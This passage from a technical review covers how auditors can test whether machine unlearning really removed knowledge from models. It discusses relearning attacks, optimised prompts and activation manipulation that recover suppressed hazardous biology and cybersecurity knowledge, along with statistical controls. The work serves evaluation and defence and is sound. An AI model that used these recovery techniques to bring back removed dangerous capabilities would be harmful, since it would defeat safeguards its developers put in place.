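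This assumes that a model trained on neither group would give similar results on both. Lee and colleagues note that this is sometimes false, so their benchmark measures how far an unlearned model's value is from a retrained model's. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) found a large difference between the groups in BookMIA, a collection of book excerpts. Its supposed training records come from books that an older model had memorised, and the others come from books first published in 2023 or later. A simple classifier that used only the words in the excerpts, and no language model, separated the two groups with a value of 0.914.

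Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, therefore ran the test on exactly retrained models before using it on unlearned ones. They used two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and two text collections, BookMIA and ArxivMIA (abstracts of scientific papers). They did three runs for each of the four combinations of model and collection. In each run, they gave one copy of the model further training on 1,000 records and another copy the same training on only 800 of them, leaving out the 200 records in the forget set. The second copy is a never-trained model with respect to this further training, though the base model may have been trained on some of the records earlier.

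Each record's score was the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the text, divided by the base model's loss on the same text. Gulati and Wunder compared the forget set with 300 records that neither copy had seen in the extra training. They accepted the test only if the retrained models averaged between 0.45 and 0.55.

| Collection | Model | Average for retrained models | Within the band? |
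|---|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | Llama | 0.474 | Yes |
| ArxivMIA | Qwen | 0.473 | Yes |
| BookMIA | Llama | 0.122 | No |
| BookMIA | Qwen | 0.257 | No |
| BookMIA, matched comparison | Qwen | 0.523 | Yes |

On BookMIA, an auditor who expected 0.5 would have concluded that models retrained without the forget set had failed to forget it. This is probably because the comparison records came from different books. Training on 800 excerpts from the older books probably made other excerpts from those books, including the forget set, easier to predict. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison records with unused ones from the same source as the forget set, the value for Qwen rose from 0.257 to 0.523.

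They made this change after seeing the failure, and only for Qwen, so it doesn't show that BookMIA always gives misleading results. But it shows that the choice of comparison records can determine the result. Testing the base models, before the extra training, would not have revealed the problem, because their values were about 0.46 on both collections.

Gulati and Wunder fixed the band before their main runs but describe it as a practical tolerance, not a statistical test. With groups of 200 and 300 records, and assuming the records are independent, sampling error alone would put a model whose true value was exactly 0.5 outside the band in about 6% of single runs.

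They then tested three families of unlearning methods on ArxivMIA with Llama, where the retrained models had passed. Besides a membership value within the band, they required three things of each unlearned model:

- **Targeted change.** The loss on the forget set had to move at least half as far as retraining moved it. The loss on the retain set could move by at most 20% of that distance.
- **Little damage.** Perplexity, another measure of how badly a model predicts text, could rise by no more than 10% on retained or held-out records.
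- **A valid run.** The training had to finish without numerical breakdown.

The retrained models met every requirement in all three runs, but no unlearning method did at any setting. Gulati and Wunder also measured how much the loss changes when training is repeated without deleting anything.

A rule based on membership alone would have accepted some badly damaged models. One method alternates between making the forget set less likely and ordinary training on the retain set. At four of the seven strengths tested, its average membership value fell within the band, but perplexity on retained records rose to between 13 times and 49 million times its earlier level. On BookMIA with the matched comparison, an aggressive version of this method scored 0.501, closer to 0.5 than the retrained models' 0.523, although it ruined the model in two of three runs. When a model predicts all text badly, the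 attack has little basis for telling members from non-members, so the membership value can resemble one produced by successful forgetting.

Averaging across runs can also hide failures. For one setting, the averages over three models met the limits on targeted change and damage, but only one of the models met both limits, and none had a membership value within the band.

Even a detector with a value far from 0.5 may not identify individual records reliably. Gulati and Wunder also tried to identify deleted training records by comparing the models before and after retraining. Their two best detectors had values above 0.99. But with one deleted record for every 100 kept, Gulati and Wunder estimate that only 37% to 79% of the records these detectors flagged would be deleted ones.

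These results come from three runs per combination, models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and one kind of membership score, so the failures of the unlearning methods may not carry over to other settings or larger models. The finding about the chance level doesn't depend on whether those failures carry over, because the BookMIA test failed on models whose extra training certainly excluded the forget set.

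### What a chance threshold can establish

In the invented audit, 144 correct answers rule out blind guessing among four equally likely options, but the auditor can't tell from the score alone how the model did better than chance. The knowledge may have survived the unlearning, or the model may have learned it during the recovery attempt. The model may also have used general knowledge or cues in the options. These last two explanations would be unlikely if the facts were random, such as invented birthdays, and the auditor shuffled plausible options. The auditor would still have to determine whether the knowledge had survived or the model had learned it during the attempt.

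A score below the bar of 115 correct answers is weaker evidence. Suppose an unlearned model still knew 20 of the 400 facts and guessed the rest. It would average 115 correct answers, so an auditor who treated every score below the bar as proof of removal would pass the model about 48% of the time.

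## Comparison with a model that never learned the material

In the invented audit, the never-trained model answered 32% of the questions correctly after the same recovery attempt. It had nothing to recover. Whatever lifted it above 25%, whether general knowledge, cues in the options or facts that the attempt taught it, could have lifted the unlearned model too. An auditor can therefore define recovery as the excess of the unlearned model over the never-trained one:

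excess = A(U) − A(N),

where A(U) is the accuracy of the unlearned model after the attempt, and A(N) is the accuracy of the never-trained model after the same attempt. In the audit, the excess is 36% − 32%, or 4 percentage points. Fresh learning, which is knowledge that the attempt itself put into a model, raises both scores and cancels out, as long as the two models learn equally well. The same subtraction works for other scores, such as the number of training steps a model needs to relearn the material.

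### Image classifiers and atypical airplanes

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues ran probably the clearest experiment of this kind in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025). They used small image classifiers because retraining them from scratch was feasible. In the main experiment, they trained the classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and then applied unlearning to 500 of the airplane images.

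A classifier trained on thousands of other airplanes will recognise a typical one whether or not it has seen that particular picture. When the forget set consisted of typical or randomly chosen images, the retrained model got nearly all of them right from the start, which left little room for the unlearned model to score higher. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore used published typicality scores to pick the most unusual airplanes, and the retrained model recognised slightly fewer than half of these.

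Every model then went through ten more passes of training on the retain set, with 0, 10 or 100 forget-set images added. The models were tested on forget-set images left out of this training. Even with no forget-set images added, accuracy on the forget set rose from about 50% to nearly 100% for three of the unlearning methods. The retrained model stayed at about 50%, so the excess over it was close to 50 points.

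When the extra training included some forget-set images, the retrained model's accuracy on the rest rose slightly because of new learning. The rise disappeared in a variant where the 500 unusual images came from all ten classes, probably because training on an unusual frog image does little to help a model classify an unusual truck image.

The design supports a causal reading because, as in a controlled trial, both kinds of model get the same extra training and the same test. Training on the retain set can't teach a model the forget-set images directly, and if it makes a model better at odd airplanes in general, the retrained model should improve too. The important remaining difference is that the unlearned models were once trained on the forget set. If unlearning had made them equivalent to retrained models, both would have scored about the same after the extra training.

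The control isn't perfect, because the unlearned models had also been through up to 100 passes of unlearning, which could in principle change how fast a model learns. But it is hard to see how this could lead a model to recognise almost every image that the unlearning had trained it to get wrong.

Siddiqui and colleagues ran each experiment only once and give no error bars, arguing that the differences were already large. That is reasonable for a gap of 50 points, because sampling error with a few hundred test images is only two or three points, and ordinary variation among retrained models is unlikely to account for the rest. The argument is weaker for some of their smaller differences. For example, one method keeps training on the retain set while shrinking the weights, and its accuracy on the forget set rose from 42% to 66%, an excess of perhaps 15 points over retrained models.

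A simple membership inference attack did not detect the problem in one of the three methods that failed badly. Its accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 52.2% for the retrained model and 50% for random guessing. Recovery was weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with images that the models had not been trained on, especially when they added few or no forget-set images. An auditor without access to the developer's training data may therefore underestimate how much knowledge a model has kept.

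### Subtracting the starting scores

A variant of the definition compares how much each model gained. If B(U) and B(N) are the two models' scores before the attempt, then

excess gain = [A(U) − B(U)] − [A(N) − B(N)].

This equals the excess minus the gap that existed before the attempt, B(U) − B(N). The two versions agree when B(U) = B(N) but can differ widely otherwise. Siddiqui and colleagues treat them as the same, stating their criterion first as a limit on the increase in accuracy and then as a limit on the final accuracy.

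In one of their results, the verdict depends on which measure is used. On a set of larger images, one unlearned model fell from 84.4% to 73.9% on the forget set after training on the retain set, while the retrained model fell from 67.5% to 63.5%. The unlearned model ended about 10 points above the retrained one, so the excess is positive. But it also lost about 6.5 points more, so the excess gain is negative. The attempt recovered nothing, because the knowledge was already evident in the unlearned model's score before training.

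The original model in the invented audit is an extreme example, since it gained only 2 points, from 70% to 72%. If the never-trained model had started at 26%, it would have gained 6 points, and the original model's excess gain would be −4 points. An auditor who relied on gains would find no recovery in the original model, even though it had never unlearned anything and its excess is 40 points.

The two measures disagree in the opposite direction when unlearning pushes a model's accuracy below that of the never-trained model. Suppose an unlearned model rises from 20% to 32% during a recovery attempt while a never-trained model stays at 32%. The excess is zero, but the excess gain is 12 points. The unlearned model may have been suppressing something, or unlearning may have damaged it and the extra training repaired the damage. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with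 TRIAGE*, call unlearning "globally destructive" if it affects general text about as much as the targeted material. If such a model's general accuracy also rises during the attempt, at least part of the gain is probably repair.

The plain excess seems the better choice for judging whether the model still holds forget-set knowledge. The gain is more useful for showing that knowledge was hidden, but only if the models start from similar scores. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) meets this condition by comparing versions of two unlearning methods that have almost the same accuracy on the forget set before the recovery attempt.

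In the invented audit, the auditor didn't measure the never-trained model's starting score, so only the plain excess can be calculated. The excess gain would be 4 points, the same as the plain excess, if that score was 26%, and 8 points if it was 30%.

### Cases where the comparison changes the verdict

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, got opposite results from the same unlearning methods on two collections of images. They worked with models that generate pictures. One had to forget the handwritten digit 1, from a collection called MNIST, and another had to forget male faces, from a collection of celebrity photographs called CelebA. They then trained each unlearned model for 50 steps on 20 images of the forgotten class, did the same with a never-trained model, and checked how many of 128 generated pictures showed that class. Their score is a ratio:

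score = change in the unlearned model ÷ change in the never-trained model.

A score of 1 means that the class came back no more readily than a new model would learn it. On MNIST, the unlearning method UNO scored 0.27 and a faster variant scored 0.29. On CelebA, they scored 1.36 and 1.53. The forgotten class reappeared in all four cases, so an auditor who looked only at the unlearned models would have reported four recoveries, but only two count as recoveries when compared with a new model.

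A ratio does not show the size of the changes, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. On CelebA, the never-trained model seems to have produced about 70 more pictures of the forgotten class out of 128, and UNO about 95 more. Random variation in the generated pictures is unlikely to explain a gap that large. But each figure comes from a single training run, so another run might give a different gap.

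A model equivalent to a never-trained one should score about 1, and these models scored far less on MNIST. Mandal and Gottwald take the low scores as a sign of successful unlearning. The scores are evidence against a recovery, but the unlearning may have made the digit harder to learn, which would itself be a trace of the forget set. Damage to the model can also produce a low score. A cruder method, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set, scored exactly 0 on MNIST, and the resulting model generated unrecognisable pictures.

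Fresh learning can be surprisingly large even when the attempt uses no real data. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, studied classifiers that had to forget a whole class of images. Their recovery attempt retrains only the last layer of the network, and does so on artificial inputs. It might seem that a classifier could recognise the forgotten class afterwards only if it had kept something. But classifiers that had never trained on the class also learned to recognise it:

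| Image collection | Never-trained models before | Mean after the attempt | Highest class after the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 32.7% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 46.7% | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 0% | 39.4% | 50.0% |

This is likely because the earlier layers learn features useful for many classes. A network trained on cars and ships may already represent trucks as similar to one another, so the last layer only has to assign them a label.

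Dehghani and colleagues compute a relearning score between 0 and 1 that combines the gain on the forgotten class with a penalty for damage to the other classes. Models never trained on the forgotten class scored as high as 0.86 on CIFAR-100, so a fixed threshold could wrongly count such a model as having failed to forget. The researchers therefore subtract the score of a model retrained without that class, and they warn that a high relearning score is not evidence that the model retained anything about the class if the difference is near zero.

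On CIFAR-10, this comparison separates unlearning methods that would otherwise all seem to have failed. After the recovery attempt, models that had unlearned by further training on the remaining classes recognised the forgotten class 32.0% of the time on average, almost the same as models never trained on that class. Two other methods reached 95% and 96%. But Dehghani and colleagues' main results give only the largest difference among the ten classes tested, which will often be positive by chance. For the first method, it is +0.18, even though the average shows no excess accuracy.

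Benchmarks for language models have begun to use the same comparison. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) trains unlearned models and a model that never learned the forget set on that set, where some improvement is certain, and compares how fast their scores improve. Many of the unlearned models learned the material faster than the never-trained model, as measured by how closely the wording of their answers matched the correct ones. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends the test to models that handle both text and images, and gives the unlearned and never-trained models the same data and training budget.

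### Information carried by a prompt

A prompt can supply knowledge without changing the weights, most obviously when it contains the answer. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and put the relevant summary before each question. Their filtered models, which had trained on data without documents related to biological threats, did well on this open-book test. This would not count as recovery, because the prompt supplied the knowledge.

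It is harder to judge a prompt that an algorithm has optimised and that looks like gibberish. Feng and colleagues estimated whether such a prompt could contain the answers to a whole test. They considered an experiment by Łucki and others, in which a prompt of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) raised an unlearned model's accuracy on about 1,300 four-option biology questions to nearly 55%. The model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so the most that the prompt can carry is

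100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits.

Picking one of four options takes two bits, so stating the right answers to 55% of the questions takes

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

The answers would therefore just fit, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the experiment can't distinguish reactivated knowledge from new information.

The true requirement is even lower than this estimate, because guessing already gets 25% right and the errors can fall on whichever questions make the prompt shortest. The theoretical minimum for 55% accuracy is about 0.29 bits per question, or roughly 380 bits in total, which fits in fewer than 30 tokens. By this standard, a prompt is almost never too short to contain the answers.

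But capacity is only an upper limit on how much information a prompt carried. Łucki and colleagues used fewer than ten questions to fit their prompt, and the answers to those amount to less than 20 bits. The procedure also used the original model, which could have supplied more information, but the procedure had no direct access to the other answers. The model being prompted would also have to decode the prompt, and it seems unlikely that an ordinary language model could extract compressed answers to 1,300 questions from 100 tokens of gibberish.

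Feng and colleagues support their estimate with an experiment. They trained a copy of a small language model on the biology test until it had overfitted, meaning it had learned the particular questions very closely. They then fitted a prompt to this copy and gave the same prompt to the ordinary model. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The ordinary model had not undergone unlearning, so the rise can't be a recovery of unlearned knowledge.

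This shows that an optimised prompt can add 14 points when there is no unlearned knowledge to recover, but not that the prompt carried answers. The model had presumably read some biology in its ordinary training, and the prompt may have helped it use what it knew or changed which option letters it preferred. The test also made injection easier than it would be in most audits, because the copy had trained on the questions, whereas an auditor's prompt usually comes from a procedure with access to only a few of them.

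Feng and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose an "injection budget", a cap on how much information an attempt may add. For prompts, a cap based on capacity would have to be very tight to exclude anything. Testing a never-trained model is more direct, since it shows how much the attempt achieves when there is nothing to recover. The auditor should repeat the whole procedure on that model, including fitting a new prompt. Reusing the unlearned model's prompt would put the never-trained model at a disadvantage and could overstate how much more the attempt achieves on the unlearned model.

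### The paired test on the invented audit

The auditor still has to find out whether an excess of 4 points could be luck. Both models answered the same 400 questions, so the auditor can compare them question by question:

| | Never-trained model right | Never-trained model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Unlearned model right** | 84 | 60 |
| **Unlearned model wrong** | 44 | 212 |

The 84 questions that both models got right and the 212 that both got wrong say nothing about which model knows more. The evidence lies in the other 104, of which the unlearned model won 60 and the never-trained model 44. The null hypothesis is that the two models have the same true accuracy, in which case each of these 104 questions is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the chance of at least 60 heads in 104 tosses:

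p = Σ C(104, i) / 2^104, summed over i from 60 to 104, ≈ 0.07.

Statisticians call this McNemar's test. It is one-sided here because only an excess favouring the unlearned model would count as a recovery, and the auditor has to choose that direction in advance. The result narrowly fails to show a recovery at the 5% cut-off, though a split of 61 to 43 would have shown one.

The same 144 correct answers had a p-value below 0.0001 when the auditor tested them against guessing, but the model that never learned the material also has most of that lead over guessing.

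Pairing makes the test more sensitive because some questions are easy for both models and others are hard for both, and pairing removes this shared variation. If the auditor had compared 36% with 32% as if they came from separate sets of questions, the p-value would have been about 0.12.

A p-value of 0.07 doesn't clear the developer. A 95% confidence interval for the true gap, which is the range of values that the data don't reject at the 5% level in a two-sided test, runs from about −1 to 9 points. The audit was also too small. If the true gap is 4 points, a test with 400 questions detects it less than half the time. For 80% power, the auditor needs about

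n = (1.645 · √d + 0.84 · √(d − g²))² / g²

questions, where g is the true gap and d is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right. With g = 0.04 and d = 0.26, as in the audit, n is about 1,000.

The number of questions needed depends heavily on d, the share of questions on which the models disagree. If they had disagreed on only 10%, about 400 questions would have been enough to detect the same gap. An auditor can therefore gain statistical power by using a comparison model that resembles the unlearned one as closely as possible.

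The test assumes that the questions are independent. It also compares only these two models, so a significant result would show that these two differ on questions of this kind. Another model that never learned the material, trained with a different random seed, might have scored 30% or 34%.

### What makes a comparison model fair

The excess isolates the influence of the forget set only if the two models have the same architecture and the same amount of training, on data that are identical apart from the forget set. If the developer removes many documents without replacing them, the model that never learned the material has less training data and may do worse for that reason alone, which would make the excess too large.

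The recovery attempt has to be equally strong for both models. An auditor who tries six learning rates on the unlearned model and keeps the best result should do the same for the model that never learned the material. Otherwise, picking the best of several results raises only the unlearned model's score.

Both models should also function properly, because damage from unlearning can lower the unlearned model's score and hide an excess over the comparison model's. No choice of comparison model corrects for this damage, but the auditor can detect it by testing both models on the retain set.

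The comparison model must be familiar with the subject and the test format but lack the facts. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 such models on data similar in structure to the forget set but without its facts. They trained another 30 that did learn the facts, and checked how well various scores told the two groups apart. On the same wording-based score as before, a randomly chosen model that had learned the facts scored higher than one that hadn't only 79% of the time. Such a score can make a model that never learned the facts appear to know them, and a comparison with a single model may mislead.

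It is hard to obtain a large language model that never learned the material. One way is to filter the training data before training begins. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered models with the same 6.9-billion-parameter architecture, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. In another version, they replaced documents removed from the final phase with scientific ones that a second filter had classified as harmless, to keep the amount of scientific text similar. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

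Two of their experiments put these models through recovery attempts:

- **Training on relevant text.** O'Brien and colleagues trained the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text related to the removed material. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as earlier models whose developers had tried to suppress such knowledge after training. Any knowledge they did gain from it was mostly fresh learning.
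- **Training on unrelated text.** They also trained the models on Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on the biology test did not improve. Models that had learned the material and then received a safeguard to suppress it quickly regained it.

The Wikipedia experiment is a language-model counterpart to Siddiqui and colleagues' result. The extra training taught the filtered models nothing about the test, so it is unlikely to have taught the safeguarded ones much either. Their gains must have come mainly from knowledge still in the weights.

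Filtered models can still score higher after some attempts to recover knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues manipulated the models' internal states during multiple-choice questions, the filtered models' scores rose surprisingly far. The same manipulation failed when the models didn't see the options together, so the researchers suspected that it had taught the models a general trick for multiple-choice questions. An auditor without a filtered model for comparison could easily have mistaken the higher score for recovered knowledge.

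The filters can miss documents that contain the forbidden facts, which makes the excess too small. They also remove harmless biology along with the dangerous kind, which can make the excess too large.

O'Brien and colleagues released the models so that researchers can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and compare the result with a filtered one. This comparison works only for that model family and subject. A company that wanted the same comparison for its own language model would have to train a second model from scratch.

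## Held-out facts when no comparison model exists

Without a never-trained model, an auditor can't measure how much a recovery attempt teaches the unlearned model, but can try to ensure that it teaches nothing relevant. Deeb and Roger therefore split the forget set at random, train the unlearned model on one part, and test it on the other, the held-out facts. If nobody could infer the held-out facts from the training facts, any gain in its score must come from knowledge already in the weights.

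Training the model on some of the unlearned facts can recover the held-out ones because the developer unlearned both sets in the same way. If the unlearning only taught the model to avoid this kind of material, that training may also undo the avoidance for the held-out facts.

Let T be the training facts, V the held-out facts and U(θ) the unlearned weights. The quantity of interest is

max over attempts of E[accuracy on V after an attempt that uses T and U(θ)],

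where E is the average over random ways of splitting the facts. The maximum is there because a fact is still in the model if any attempt can bring it out. An auditor who tries only one kind of attempt gets a lower bound.

The argument assumes that the facts are independent. Someone who had all the other facts and the rest of the training data should still find it practically impossible to guess the remaining one. This assumption can be tested, because if it holds, training on T should not raise accuracy on V in a model not previously trained on either.

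Suppose the attempt in the invented audit was training on other forget-set facts, and the auditor had no never-trained model. The unlearned model's correct answers rose from 104 to 144. Suppose 76 answers changed from wrong to right and 36 from right to wrong. If the training had made no difference, a split at least this lopsided would have a probability of about 0.0001, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Under the independence premise, the auditor would attribute the full gain of 10 percentage points to knowledge still in the weights.

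The never-trained model scored 32% after the same training. The premise would hold if that model had started at 32%, but would be false if it had started at 26% and gained 6 points from the training. Further tests of the unlearned model alone cannot distinguish between these two cases.

### Deeb and Roger's experiment

Deeb and Roger used Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and four sets of facts. They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions, trained the model on four parts (628 questions) and scored it on the fifth.

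| Facts | Protection against inference | When the model learned them | Accuracy relative to the original model after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of 20th-century events | Separate events | Main training | At least 88% |
| MMLU exam questions | Held-out questions come from different subjects | Main training | At least 88% |
| WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity | A filter for near-duplicates and questions that test a shared skill | Main training | At least 88% |
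| Birth years of invented people | Random names and years | An extra round of training | Under 35% for two unlearning methods, high for the third |

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods. One makes forget-set text less likely while continuing to train on the retain set. Another, called RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity when it reads forget-set text. The last trains the model on wrong answers. They used plain sentences for unlearning and four-option questions for the recovery attempt and the scoring. Their main results cover only unlearned models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set.

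The result for the first three sets is strong evidence of suppression. Each score is an average over two choices of held-out facts, 314 questions in all, so sampling error is at most about 5.5 points either way. The model is also unlikely to have recovered so much by inferring answers from the training facts. For example, learning the year Pac-Man came out does not help it answer the question of whether Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1971, 1973, 1975 or 1978.

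Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the historical events until the model's accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing. Further training still restored much of its accuracy on the held-out years, so the recovery was not simply a result of weak unlearning.

The birthdays come closest to satisfying the premise, because Deeb and Roger generated them at random, but their result is harder to interpret. The model that had never seen them scored 31.2% after the same training. That would be 49 right answers on one part of 157 questions, and random guessing would get at least 49 about 5% of the time. Since 31.2% was the best result they could get, luck is a plausible explanation, though the model could also have picked up a small cue. Either way, a model that still knew most of the birthdays would score clearly higher.

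If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, the two low results correspond to accuracy below about 35%, barely above the 31.2% scored by a model that never knew them. The two methods may really have removed the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that this was easy because a short extra round of training makes only superficial changes to a model.

A small flaw in the data had earlier given the opposite result. In the first version of the birthday set, a few names appeared more than once, with different birthdays. With these duplicates present, training on some of the facts brought back the others. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods. They don't explain why. Simple copying seems unlikely, since a repeated name came with the wrong year. An auditor should therefore check each fact, even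 if the facts were randomly generated.

Deeb and Roger tested whether the recovery attempt can find knowledge that is certainly present by building a model with hidden birthdays. They taught it the birthdays while freezing the upper half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them while freezing the lower half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays but stayed at 82% on the others. Training on some of the unlearned birthdays raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%, so the attempt can work even when only some birthdays are hidden. It also worked on a model whose developers had tried to make further training difficult, although this took a wider search over training settings.

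Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the design could miss facts that are still in the model. If each fact were hidden in a different part of the network, undoing the suppression of some might leave the others suppressed. The design also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which developers can't divide into hundreds of pieces that don't help with one another.

### Later uses of the design

Researchers still use Deeb and Roger's 2024 design to test newer methods. *RepSelect* (2026) trains on half of the facts and scores the other half by the probability of the correct answer instead of by accuracy. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) keeps the original ratio of training to held-out facts but makes 100 passes through the training facts. It reports about 30 times the robustness of earlier methods, even when general damage from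 unlearning is limited to 0.1%.

Some newer methods do much better than those of 2024. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, a model unlearned with one combination of techniques scored 22.8% on held-out biology questions, and further training raised this only to 26.4%. But with a different combination, tested on cybersecurity questions, the score rose from 28.0% to 50.5%. The finding that unlearning mostly hides pretrained knowledge therefore still holds for some methods, but no longer for all.

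A score near chance may also mean that the auditor trained on the wrong facts. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) tests a method that unlearns the forget set in stages. When the set was split into two parts, A and B, training on A gave a recovery rate of 0.95 for B, but training on B gave only 0.26 for A. With three parts, the rate for A was 0.06 after training on C, 0.42 after training on B, and 0.58 after training on both. An auditor who trained only on C would have concluded that almost none of A was left. This is close to the blind spot that Deeb and Roger described. It gives auditors a reason to try several splits, including ones that follow the order of the unlearning if they know it.

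Later work also supports their suspicion about the birthdays. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compares real faces with invented identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones, in models that handle both text and images. The models had learned the invented items in an extra round of training, and during unlearning their performance collapsed much faster on those items than on the real ones. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) reports that basic unlearning methods also seem to work better in language models on knowledge from extra training than on knowledge from the main training.

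The independence of invented facts is easy to defend, but such facts may be unusually easy to remove. Facts from the main training are more realistic, but the auditor rarely has a model that lacks them, so their independence is harder to show. For biology questions, the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released could serve as that comparison. An auditor could train one of them on T and see whether its accuracy on V rises.

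A gain on held-out facts can also come from repairing a damaged model. In one of Ataee and Triantafillou's tests, further training partly repaired a collapsed model instead of restoring the targeted knowledge. Damaged models don't always gain much, though, since three badly damaged versions of another model gained at most about one point.

### Testing the independence premise

Phi-1.5 improved on held-out questions about TOFU's fictitious authors after Feng and colleagues trained it on 100, 200 or 500 of their 2,000 multiple-choice questions. It improved even though it had no knowledge of these people to recover and the facts seem independent, since one invented author's life should reveal nothing about another's.

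Feng and colleagues conclude that TOFU contains spurious correlations, and they describe the training and held-out questions as covering distinct people. But they don't say that they kept each author's ten questions in the same set. If they drew 500 questions at random, about 94% of the authors would appear in the training questions. Some of the gain could then come from related facts about the same person, such as a birthplace that hints at a nationality. The rest could come from practice with the format or from cues in the wrong options. The experiment shows that the premise failed for this test, but not which of these explains the gain.

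An older and simpler safeguard, which Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) require in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, is to keep direct answers to the test questions out of the relearning data. They object to an earlier evaluation that trained a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked it about Harry Potter's friends.

In their own test on TOFU, they chose one book by each of ten authors and removed every question that mentioned it from the data used to retrain the unlearned model. One test question names a book by the invented writer Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti and asks for another. The original model answered "Le Petit Sultan" and the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After retraining, the model answered "Le Petit Sultan" again. Retraining recovered more than 70% of the missing titles when the unlearning had been light, but it was less successful after longer unlearning.

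This rule is weaker than independence, because a text can contain clues without stating the answer. Hu, Fu and colleagues therefore ran a control, giving the same training to a model that had never learned about TOFU's fictional authors. It recovered none of the titles, so the clues in the training data were not enough by themselves, at least for that model.

The control showed no fresh learning, while Feng and colleagues' experiment showed a significant amount, even though both used Phi-1.5 and TOFU. The difference in scoring probably explains much of this. A model that has learned only roughly what TOFU's answers look like may choose the right option from four, but is very unlikely to produce an exact book title. Independence therefore depends on how the auditor asks about the facts as well as on the facts themselves, so a control that uses written answers doesn't justify a test that uses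 multiple choice.

A model can also associate facts that can't be inferred from one another. Hu, Fu and colleagues trained a model on lists of common first names in which "Mark" came straight after "Anthony". They unlearned the lists, then trained the model on text that stopped at "Anthony". With seven repetitions of the pair in the original data, the model produced "Anthony Mark" on all 100 test prompts after the longest retraining. With three repetitions it did so on 23, and with one repetition on none. A model that had never seen the lists didn't produce the pair after the same retraining, so the link must have come from the weights. This kind of association makes the attempt more sensitive without violating the premise, and it suggests that an auditor is more likely to miss facts with few links to the training facts.

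### Similar sentences as a trigger

If training on some material can bring back other material, the auditor's choice of training material matters. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built the BLUR benchmark, with relearning texts of high, medium and low relevance to the forgotten subject. The low-relevance text is "lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler. They found that relearning works better when the text is related to the subject.

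Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They point out that the relearning texts in BLUR differ in length, so a model that goes through each text once gets more training from the longer ones. When they gave every text the same number of training steps and compared the best scores reached during training, most of the advantage of relevant texts disappeared. For the Harry Potter questions, the filler text worked about as well as the others.

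They then used TOFU to separate subject from sentence structure. The model had to forget ten authors, and the test asked for authors' full names. One training set had other questions about the same people. The other asked for full names, but of authors whom the model was supposed to remember. To measure structural similarity, Yoon, Hong and colleagues counted the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another:

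similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer sentence).

The questions about other people's names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same people. Training on the questions about other people's names also recovered far more. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, a few steps of this training brought the forgotten names back, while training on the questions about the same people recovered nothing.

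The likely reason is that unlearning most strongly suppresses the wording that many answers share, such as "The full name of the author is". Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that the unlearned model was much less likely to produce these stock phrases, but the names themselves were less suppressed. Training on similar sentences restores the phrase, and the model can then produce the name. When the researchers paraphrased the forget set into varied sentences before unlearning it, the forgotten names did not return after 50 unlearning steps.

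A control supports this interpretation. Yoon, Hong and colleagues gave both kinds of training to a model that had never learned about the ten authors. It named none of them at any step they checked, so the sentences didn't reveal the names.

An auditor should therefore choose training facts that resemble the held-out facts in form as well as subject. Deeb and Roger do this by using the same question format for both. Matching the form makes the attempt more sensitive to hidden knowledge, but it also makes fresh learning more likely. A model that lacks the held-out facts can learn cues from the shared form and improve, as may have happened in Feng and colleagues' experiment. So the auditor should test the premise that such a model would not improve, using the same format and training data as in the audit.

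### Facts that no model has learned

Another substitute for a never-trained model is a set of facts that no model has been taught. The auditor invents facts of the same kind as those in the forget set and asks the unlearned model about both. If the unlearning worked, the model should do no better on the forgotten facts than on the invented ones. Yang and Yeung built a test on this idea in 2026.

Yang and Yeung taught each of nine small language models, none with more than 1.7 billion parameters, four nonsense facts to be forgotten later and four to be retained. They repeated this five times per model, which gave 45 combinations of model and repetition, and applied several unlearning methods to these at different settings. For each combination, they also trained a comparison model by repeating the same training without the facts to be forgotten. The test doesn't use these comparison models,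 but Yang and Yeung used them to check it.

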